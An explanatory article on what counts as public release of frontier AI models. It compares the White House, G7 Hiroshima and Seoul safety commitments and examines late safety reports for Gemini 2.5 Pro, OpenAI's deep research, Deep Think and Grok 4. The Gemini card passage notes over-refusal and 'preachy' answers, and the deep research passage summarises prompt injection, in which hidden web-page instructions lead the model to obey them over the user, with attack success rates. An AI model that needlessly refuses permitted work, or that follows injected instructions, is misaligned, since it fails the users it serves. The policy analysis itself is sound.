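# What counts as public deployment of a frontier AI model

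## Which safety promises depend on a model being released?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. Since 2023 the companies that build such models have promised several governments that they will test them for serious dangers and report publicly on them. Many of these promises take effect when a company "releases" or "deploys" a model. Broadly, deploying a model means making it available for use, but companies do this in stages, and they and their critics disagree about which stage counts. One company may put a model on its website for anyone to try and call it experimental. Another may sell access only through its most expensive subscription, or offer it only to organisations it has picked. Whether either company has kept its promises can depend on what "release"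 means, and none of the three main sets of promises defines the word.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can let people send requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface for other software), and can widen that access gradually.

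| Level of access | Who can use the model |
|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems, for practical work |
| Trusted testers | A few outsiders who examine the model before others get it |
| Restricted release | People or organisations that the company has selected or vetted |
| Paid-tier release | Anyone who buys a particular subscription, with no vetting |
| Open experimental or preview release | Anyone, but the company labels the version as unfinished |
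| General availability | Any customer who wants it, as a finished product |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who copies the file and runs it on their own machines |

Companies skip some of these rows and combine others, for instance by offering a preview only to subscribers. "Experimental" differs from the other rows because it is a company's label for a version and doesn't specify how many people can use it.

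Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed an earlier scheme that later papers have adopted. Its six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. The levels mostly follow the technical means of access, so they miss the distinctions that matter most in disputes about whether a model is "out". A free chatbot that its maker calls experimental and a finished one would both count as hosted access, and a subscription tier has no level of its own.

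A model at the internal-use end of the table can still reach the public. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a paper on copyright and the generative AI supply chain, gives the example of a Google language model built into Google Search. People outside the company see the model's effects although nobody has offered them the model itself. At the other end, a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data or code, so *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and cut people off, an arrangement that Toby Shevlane named "structured access", according to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, because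 the developer cannot exercise it over copies on other people's machines.

### Model cards and dangerous-capability evaluations

A model card is a document in which a company describes a model and reports its safety tests. The idea dates from 2018, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), and at first covered only a single machine-learning model. Meta later argued for system cards, reasoning that risk arises from the whole product (the data, the model and the software around it). AI companies now use both names for much the same document, but the contents vary widely. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers biological risk and red-teaming by several outside organisations, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covers cyberattack exercises and the risks of letting the model act on its own, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). The same paper reviewed 100 model cards and found technical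 categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. A published card is therefore weak evidence that a company has reported the tests that matter most.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. Before the public release of GPT-4, OpenAI had outside red-teamers test whether the model could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, add to cyber risk, create dangers through its use of tools, or replicate itself, according to the company's update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. The results apply to the version tested, which may differ from the version customers get. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting,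 would therefore have evaluators disclose any tests on earlier versions and the timeline from testing to publication.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two of them depend on release. In the first commitment, the companies promise a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". In the sixth, they promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as a company can responsibly disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's "fitness for deployment".

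The document has no definition of a public release, or of "major" or "significant". A company could fairly argue that the word "public" excludes internal use and trials with a few trusted testers, but it would struggle to argue the same for a version that anyone can open in a browser. Releases to subscribers or hand-picked customers lie somewhere between, and the document does not cover them.

"Within scope" is also ambiguous. The July promises cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover practically every flagship model since. If it means the frontier on the day of each launch, they don't cover a very capable model when a rival has launched a slightly better one the week before. The list of named models fits the first reading better, but the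 document doesn't rule out the second.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September 2023 under a different threshold. Their version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". Nvidia therefore has to report on a model that surpasses its own previous best, while the threshold for Google, which signed in July, is the best model in the industry.

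The sixth commitment sets no date for the report. The better argument for publishing it by the time of release is the reason the companies accept in that commitment, that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use". If the report appears a month after people start using a model, they have gone a month without that information. This argument rests on the commitment's purpose, though, and a company can reply that the text contains no deadline. The preface describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and lists publication of the test results as part of that duty, but it is weak ground for holding a company to a deadline because the White House wrote it.

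Nobody can enforce these commitments. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government had also created no mechanism for monitoring them. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Perhaps more relevant here, the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 individual scores, and the team names ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. They counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company can score zero on an indicator for work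 it did but did not disclose.

The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, that did not undo the commitments Biden's government had obtained from the companies. The companies said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document has no test for when that has happened, or for whether a state or European law would count.

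### The Hiroshima code of October 2023

The G7 countries issued a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The wording is softer than in Washington, as the G7 "call on" organisations to act and nearly every duty is a "should". Under Action 1 of the official text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, testing should take place at several checkpoints and "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Under Action 3, developers should publish transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems".

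This code refers to "releases" without the word "public", so it covers a release to selected customers more easily than the White House text does. It also has no clause about exceeding the frontier. Otherwise the gaps are the same. The code doesn't define "deployment", "placement on the market" or "release", though the pairing of the first two suggests that the drafters meant separate events, since a company can let people use a model without selling it. Action 3 mentions red-teaming to judge a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". That phrase would put the line at the end of development, and a version that its maker calls experimental could fall on either side. Under the code, developers should keep their reports up to date, but there is no deadline for the first one.

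The G7 promised to work on monitoring, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, took on that work through its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. The framework opened in February 2025, drew 25 company reports in its first round and has since reached version 2.0. OECD staff check that a company has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not verify the substance, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025). One question is how a company's public documentation reflects "new significant releases", and the company itself decides which of its releases were significant.

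### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments presented the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, in the UK government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. More joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows additions in February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20.

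Paragraph I of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, commits signatories to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They will also assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and should consider outside evaluators' results, again as appropriate. Under paragraph IV, they will, in the extreme, not "develop or deploy" a model if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds they have set. The duty to assess therefore begins before deployment, but deployment is the only fixed deadline for an assessment.

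The text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, whereas matching them was not enough under the White House wording of July 2023. It does not define "deploy", so it is unclear whether a company deploys a model when its own engineers use it. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the omission of internal deployment regrettable at the time, since much of the risk may come from companies using AI to develop more AI. Definitions of deployment have to come from the companies' own safety frameworks or from newer laws.

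Three passages deal with openness, and none of them depends on a release:

- In the preamble the signatories commit themselves to "current best practices", among them to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
- In paragraph VII they promise "public transparency on the implementation" of the paragraphs before it, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. What they hold back from the public they should share with trusted actors such as their home governments.
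- In paragraph VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks. A company can satisfy this by stating that no outsider took part. It cannot satisfy it by silence.

The preamble's pledge has no release trigger, so a company cannot escape it by arguing that a version was never properly released. But the pledge doesn't clearly require a report for each model, let alone one by launch day, and a company might claim to meet paragraph VII with a general account of its methods. Critics can find some support in the phrase "current best practices" if the better companies were publishing a card at launch. In March 2025, the AI newsletter Transformer contrasted Google with its rivals on roughly those grounds, although it noted that OpenAI had launched its Deep Research tool without a card.

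The only firm deadline in the document applies to safety frameworks, which each signatory had to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking any of these promises. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in the UK government's press release that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the promises.

### Testing is one duty and publishing another

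All three texts contain a promise to test and a promise to report, and a company can keep one while breaking the other. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts explicitly put testing before deployment, and the White House preface has the same order. None of the three sets a date for the reports. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). If that was true, Google had not released an untested model, but it could still be faulted for not reporting.

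Critics also conflate the two. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, treats late publication as a breach of the "spirit" of paragraph I, which covers risk assessment and does not require publication. The group's complaint under paragraph VIII, that Google would not state whether governments had tested the model, is stronger because that paragraph specifically promises an explanation.

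The confusion is understandable because outsiders can see whether and when a company publishes a report, but they cannot watch the tests. Transformer argued about the same launch that without a model card, nobody outside Google could know whether it had run any safety evaluations. The report is the public's main evidence that the testing took place, so a missing report leaves both promises in doubt even if the company has broken only one.

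The distinction also limits what a company gains by calling a version experimental. The reporting duties in the White House and Hiroshima texts start at a "significant" release, so the label can help a company avoid them if one accepts that an experimental version isn't a significant release. The label doesn't help with the Seoul pledge to report publicly, because that pledge doesn't depend on a release. Under paragraph I, a company that tested before anyone outside got access doesn't need the label.

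## Was Gemini 2.5 Pro deployed while Google called it experimental?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. When journalists asked why, the company said that the release was experimental and that the card would come later. This led to a five-month dispute over whether a model can have hundreds of millions of users and still not count as deployed.

### From the launch to the parliamentarians' letter

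Google DeepMind, the division of Google that builds the Gemini models, launched "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" with a post titled *Gemini 2.5*. In it, Kavukcuoglu (2025), the division's chief technology officer, called the model Google's most intelligent. He said it ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference, and led on several science and mathematics tests. Developers could try it immediately in Google AI Studio, a website for working with Gemini models, but in the Gemini app only Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it. The post does not discuss safety testing, and Transformer pointed out that week that the word "safety" does not appear in it.

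Within days, Google opened the model to free users. According to TIME, the app had hundreds of millions of them, and Google explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Google's monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, lists the model as "available to all Gemini users", with "experimental" still in brackets after its name. The timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* dates free public access to 25 March itself. Both accounts could be right if AI Studio was already free, since the launch post limits only the app to subscribers. Either way, anyone could use the model by the end of March.

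On 2 April, the spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", Nolan and Kahn reported. (Google staff outside the team that built the model run assurance evaluations to inform the decision to release it.) The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch the explanation that became central to the dispute. According to TIME's summary, she said there was no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google releases such versions in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them. It would publish a model card at the production launch, describing safety tests it had already done.

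Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and by then Google was calling the model a "preview". The card gives results from automated tests for ordinary content violations. On text prompts, for instance, the violation rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google named the model's main safety limitations as refusing too often and sounding "preachy". The card lists evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities, but gives no results for them. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The card doesn't mention testers from outside the company.

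Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have a new policy of withholding results until a model reaches all Google users. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that all Gemini users had been able to use the model since March.

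On 28 April, 34 days after the launch, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included evaluation results. According to TIME, it reported significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and it referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google updated the card again on 9 May. This version, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), shows how the company reached its conclusions. Google's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning.

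Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for one of them, "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model at that level would cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. On a new benchmark of the skills attackers need, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones. On an older set of hacking contests, it solved 10 of 13 medium challenges and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google thought revised versions might reach the critical level in the next few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. People had been using the model for more than a month before Google published any of these findings.

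Google had promised a full technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), includes the evaluations for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive behaviour. Fortune dates it to late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). According to PauseAI, none of the documents from April to June names the outside testers or discloses whether any government took part. The group called a protest for 30 June and expected it to be its largest so far, with more than 100 people.

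On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Sixty parliamentarians had signed it, and the page now lists 63. They sit in both houses at Westminster and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and they include the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The signatories made three demands:

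1. Google should define deployment in line with common understanding: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed".
2. It should publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should state which government agencies and independent organisations test the model, and exactly when.

### How good was Google's defence?

Google's separate statements together make a coherent case that it had tested the model before anyone outside could use it, that the experimental stage was for gathering feedback, and that the model card would come with the finished product. In April a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller safety report would appear "once per model family". In August the company told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made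 in Seoul.

There is some sense in this. Users find faults that a company's testers miss, and a card for a version that will change within weeks soon goes out of date. Google had to revise the card in May, when it released a new version of the model. For a trial with a few thousand people, publishing the card at the end would be defensible.

Every user of the app already had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro when Doshi spoke, so it was not in a trial of that kind, and the rollout was no longer "limited", if it ever had been. Google also called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release" in its launch post. The White House promise applies to "public releases", and it is hard to see how that could exclude a version that Google called a release and gave to the public.

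The model also stayed the same when Google changed its label in April. Google explained in a footnote to the May card that the earlier "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the experimental version of 25 March. So on 3 April Doshi gave the experimental label as the reason the model had no card, and 13 days later the same model had one. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as it said, it could have published the same card then.

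Under Doshi's rule, a model that never reaches a production launch also never gets a card. This apparently happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of all its cards, has none for that model, and a footnote explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google later published some of the model's test results as a comparison in the card for 2.5 Pro.

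### When did Google test for dangerous capabilities?

Google's claim to have tested before release matters more than the label because it answers the most serious charge, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. In the April card, Google wrote that it ran a range of evaluations "prior to release", including the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations. But that card is for the preview, so "release" could mean the launch in March or the relabelling in April. The May version drops "prior to release" from the passage and moves the framework's tests to a separate section, though these changes may only be editorial.

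In the May card, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. Google sets each alert threshold far enough below the critical level to leave room for some progress. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will also stay under the critical level. It runs additional tests when capabilities jump exceptionally. Under this approach, Google did not have to run dangerous-capability evaluations on each new model before letting people use it.

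Google applied the same reasoning to the 6 May version. The March model had reached the alert threshold only for cyber, so Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the new version and inferred the rest from the March results.

The spokesperson's statement of 2 April also fits this reading. It mentions development and assurance evaluations, which the cards describe mostly in terms of content policies and the model's general behaviour. Everything Google told the press could therefore be true whether it ran the biological and cyber tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before or after the public launch. Neither version of the card gives dates for the tests.

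The inference from Gemini 2.0 was right that 2.5 Pro would stay below the critical levels. But 2.5 Pro was good enough at hacking to set off an alert, which Google could learn only by testing it. If the tests came after launch, Google was relying on its safety margin while the public used the model. I would not call that testing before deployment, as most readers of the promise would understand it.

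### What UK AISI received, and when

For five months Google would not say publicly whether any government had tested the model. Nolan and Kahn asked in April about the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, but the spokesperson's statement did not address the question. The silence was noticeable because Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate.

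At the end of August, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated this as the main news in the TIME article and noted that nobody had confirmed it before.

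In the same exchange, Google stated that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including checks by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Both statements can be true only if development continues after the public has the model. This again relies on the argument that the model was experimental, which helps Google more here than it did with the model card. UK AISI may well have had the model before deployment if deployment happened at the production launch, but not if it happened in March.

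Some critics plausibly infer that no outsider tested the model before launch, but TIME's article has no dates for the other testers. Google's late delivery of the model to a government institute is also weak evidence about when it gave the model to a private firm.

### Which charges hold?

Google did not break its promise to the White House by launching Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, because the text sets no deadline. The duty to report did apply, since the model was clearly a significant public release and, by Google's own account, beat the rest of the industry. Google published a report with dangerous-capability results 34 days after the launch. In the week of the launch, Transformer accused the company of breaking its promise, but at that point Google had at most not kept it yet. The G7's Hiroshima code leads to the same result.

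Some people who share the parliamentarians' concern about AI have also objected to their letter on the basis of the missing deadline. They add that Meta and xAI have a far worse record of publishing evaluations than Google, and that launch day is a poor deadline because much of the danger comes from models a company is using internally. A launch-day deadline might also push safety staff to rush their tests, so allowing an extra month could produce better reports.

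The letter's defenders reply that a promise to inform people implies informing them in time to be useful, and that Google could have written two months into its commitments if it wanted that long. That is reasonable, and reporting after 22 or 34 days did break the spirit of the commitments, but it did not breach their wording because they set no deadline.

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group singled out Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). Worse conduct by other companies is a reason to write to them too, but it doesn't affect whether Google kept its word.

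The defenders' better reply is about testing and outside scrutiny rather than the date of the report. Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, Google promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and nobody has shown that it failed to. Google says it tested the model, and even an inference from the previous generation is an assessment of a sort. The charge that Google broke the wording of the commitment is therefore unproven, though it would be much stronger if the biological and cyber tests turned out to have come after the launch.

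UK AISI's late access also falls under paragraph I, and it too breaches only the spirit of that paragraph. Companies need to consider outside results only "as appropriate", so Google could decide that it did not need UK AISI's results before March. But a government institute that receives a model after the public does cannot warn people before they are exposed to it, and early warning is a large part of why such institutes exist.

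Paragraph VII, the general promise of transparency, is a poor basis for a complaint because Google had a published framework and eventually published results under it. The signatories can fairly object to the delay, but Paragraph VII sets no deadline either.

The accusation succeeds on Paragraph VIII, the promise to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. Google's spokesperson did not answer when journalists asked about this, and the explanation was not in its model cards either. The omission matters because Google wrote in the May card that it ran no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks itself, and that its outside testers covered chemistry. It then reported only its internal results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For that part of the chemical risk, readers had to rely on unnamed testers whose findings they could not see.

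Google could answer that paragraph VIII concerns its general process and doesn't require an account of every model. But in what appears to be its response to the OECD's questionnaire for AI companies, Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" where it needs their expertise. A reader cannot tell from this whether governments take part at all. Google could also answer that paragraph VIII has no deadline, so its disclosure to TIME in August met it. The same argument works for the reports, but it is weaker here because Google told reporters in April that a safety report was on its way and gave no such assurance about government testing. It also left a direct question unanswered until a letter from 60 parliamentarians was about to appear. On the ordinary meaning of "explain", Google was in breach until then, and when it did explain, it listed names without saying what most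 of them had tested.

The letter should have been more careful with some details of this charge. It says the first model card came "a month later", when the gap was 22 days, and it omits the evaluation results that Google added on 28 April. But its definition of deployment does settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was deployed. A model that anyone on the internet can use is deployed in any ordinary sense, whatever its maker calls it, and anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro by the end of March at the latest. The definition is less helpful for the model's first days in the Gemini app, when only subscribers could select it there, or for a model that a company offers only to chosen customers.

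### Did Google change its practice?

Google again did not present its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, as a finished product. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced the model "in preview" on 18 November 2025, and Google made it available across a range of its products the same day. This time the label did not delay the model card, which must have been online by 18 November because Google DeepMind's list of cards gives that date for the latest update.

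Google covered dangerous capabilities in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report is dated only November, so it was published no later than 12 days after the launch. Even a 12-day wait would be about three weeks shorter than the wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's report.

Judging by the dates, Google has a good record of publishing model cards for its 2026 models. Its list shows only when Google last updated each card, which proves that the card existed by that day but not that it was new. Those dates are 19 February for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 May for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2 September for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026), so its card was available from the start. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported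 in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), but the card's date is 13 October. Google may have published the card with the announcement or at any point in the following two weeks.

Google's safety reporting has improved more in timing than in detail. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind promises full evaluation results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found only a summary. He wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the tests and reported that the model reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Google also claimed gains in AI research ability and on its misalignment tests, but without enough detail for readers to judge them. Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini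 3.6 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses.

This resembles the policy Google announced in April 2025 of one full report per model family. It avoids repetition when successive models are nearly alike. The risk, which Bankston raised at the time, is that a variant can behave quite differently from the model covered by the full report.

Google's handling of outside testers has changed least. Mowshowitz complained on his blog, thezvi, that the documents for Gemini 3 Pro still did not name the testers, although known testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release. The parliamentarians had asked for those names less than three months earlier.

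## Does a release to paying subscribers count?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to paying subscribers in Google's app for only a few days. Other models have stayed behind a paywall for weeks, and companies keep some versions permanently in their most expensive plan. Anyone who pays can use such a model, but most people never will. OpenAI appeared to treat this kind of release as a lesser event in February 2025, when it sold access to a tool called deep research for more than three weeks before publishing a safety report.

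### Deep research went on sale before its system card

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who could make up to 100 queries a month (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). Pro subscribers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got it three days later. A Pro plan cost $200 a month (Engadget, *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users*). On 25 February OpenAI extended the tool to Team, Edu and Enterprise customers and to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month according to Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025). On 24 April free users got access to a lighter version that ran on a smaller model, with a limit of five queries a month.

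OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, the day Plus users got access. That was 23 days after the Pro launch by OpenAI's own dates, though TIME reports 22. In a note it added to the launch post on 3 February, OpenAI called the Pro launch a "limited release" and promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

OpenAI wrote in the note that it had tested the model and rated it "medium" risk under its Preparedness Framework, which at the time allowed the company to deploy models rated medium or lower. It did not claim that a limited release needed less testing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) repeats that the safety tests, the framework's evaluations and the internal reviews all came before Pro users had the tool. OpenAI used the three weeks after that release for more human and automated testing of selected risks. Outsiders can't check that sequence, but I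 know of nothing that contradicts it.

OpenAI treated the Pro launch as a deployment when it decided what to test, but not when it decided what to publish. This is hard to justify, because the card contains information that the first customers had reason to know. For example, it covers the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the model obeys them instead of the user. One such attack using images worked in 18.5% of trials before OpenAI added its protections and in 2.6% afterwards. OpenAI warned that real attackers would probably use more advanced methods than its tests did. In the launch post, OpenAI told subscribers that the model could invent facts and show misplaced confidence, but did not mention prompt injection.

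The card also describes an outside tester who used deep research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI rated deep research medium for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating.

Fortune (2025) counted the episode as a failure to publish in time. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, no promise included a deadline. But the reports promised to the White House were meant to inform users, who include Pro subscribers.

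The practice didn't last long. Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and published its system card the same day, although that model also went first to Pro subscribers and paying developers. In the card, OpenAI (2025) referred to its safety evaluations "prior to deployment", so it evidently thought a preview could be a deployment. OpenAI also published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, the day it built deep research into the new agent.

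### Google's Deep Think modes

In Deep Think mode, Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, only to subscribers to its Ultra plan (Willison 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). The plan cost $249.99 a month in the United States, and subscribers got only "a few prompts" a day, according to 9to5Google.

This time Google published the safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), on the day of release and referred readers to it in the launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. The card contains results from a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Google ran them because of what it called "exceptional differences" between this model and the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro it had tested before.

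Gemini 2.5 Pro, the free model, had reached the alert threshold only for cyberattacks. Deep Think also reached it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, at which a model could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. Eight experts from Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with Deep Think. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches at some stages but did not consistently get past all the hard steps.

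Google therefore launched Deep Think with extra safeguards. It blocked dangerous answers, monitored use and could close the accounts of people who misused the model. Before the launch, its internal safety council reviewed the argument that these measures were enough. Google reported interim results from outside testing and said that some of it was unfinished. That is a reasonable way to publish on time, and it weakens the excuse that a report has to wait for the final version.

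Google was less careful with the next generation. It launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but held back its Deep Think mode for further safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Ultra subscribers got the mode in December. Google's post *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced "a major upgrade" to it on 12 February 2026. Ultra subscribers could use the upgrade immediately, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply for access through the API. The post reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with the 45.1% Google had reported for the December version, but does not mention a safety report.

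Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card, but Google had not published one. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google first made a statement it had to correct. Google then said that its safety framework did not strictly require anything for this upgrade, but that it had done additional testing and would share the results soon.

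Google DeepMind reported those results in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which was online by 19 February, so the wait was a week at most. The company's list of model cards has no separate entry for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

The delay was only a week, but according to Mowshowitz, the upgraded Deep Think was Gemini 3.1 Pro running in a special configuration, before Google had announced that model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, likewise calls the upgrade the technical foundation of the new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), however, describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro. A subscriber checking the upgrade's safety would naturally have looked at the documents for Gemini 3 Pro, which, if Mowshowitz is right, covered an older model.

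### The late card for Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 for paying subscribers and developers. It reserved a stronger version, Grok 4 Heavy, for a plan that cost $300 a month. Heavy sets several copies of the model to work on the same question and compares their answers.

On 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, but xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August. xAI may have posted the card quietly and TIME missed it, or the card may have gone online after that date. Even if xAI published the card on 20 August, customers had already been using the model for six weeks.

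Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in July that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4. If he is right, xAI's fault was the same as OpenAI's with deep research, except that the wait for the report was at least 19 days longer and xAI announced no date for it.

### Does a high price make a release less public?

The White House promise applies to "public" releases, and "public" usually means open to anyone, however many people take it up. A release to anyone who will pay is public in that sense, just as an expensive book is still published. The simplest argument for exempting these releases is that few people use them, which does reduce the opportunities for misuse but doesn't change who can get access. OpenAI's phrase "limited release" was accurate about the number of users, but the only thing limiting them was whether they would pay.

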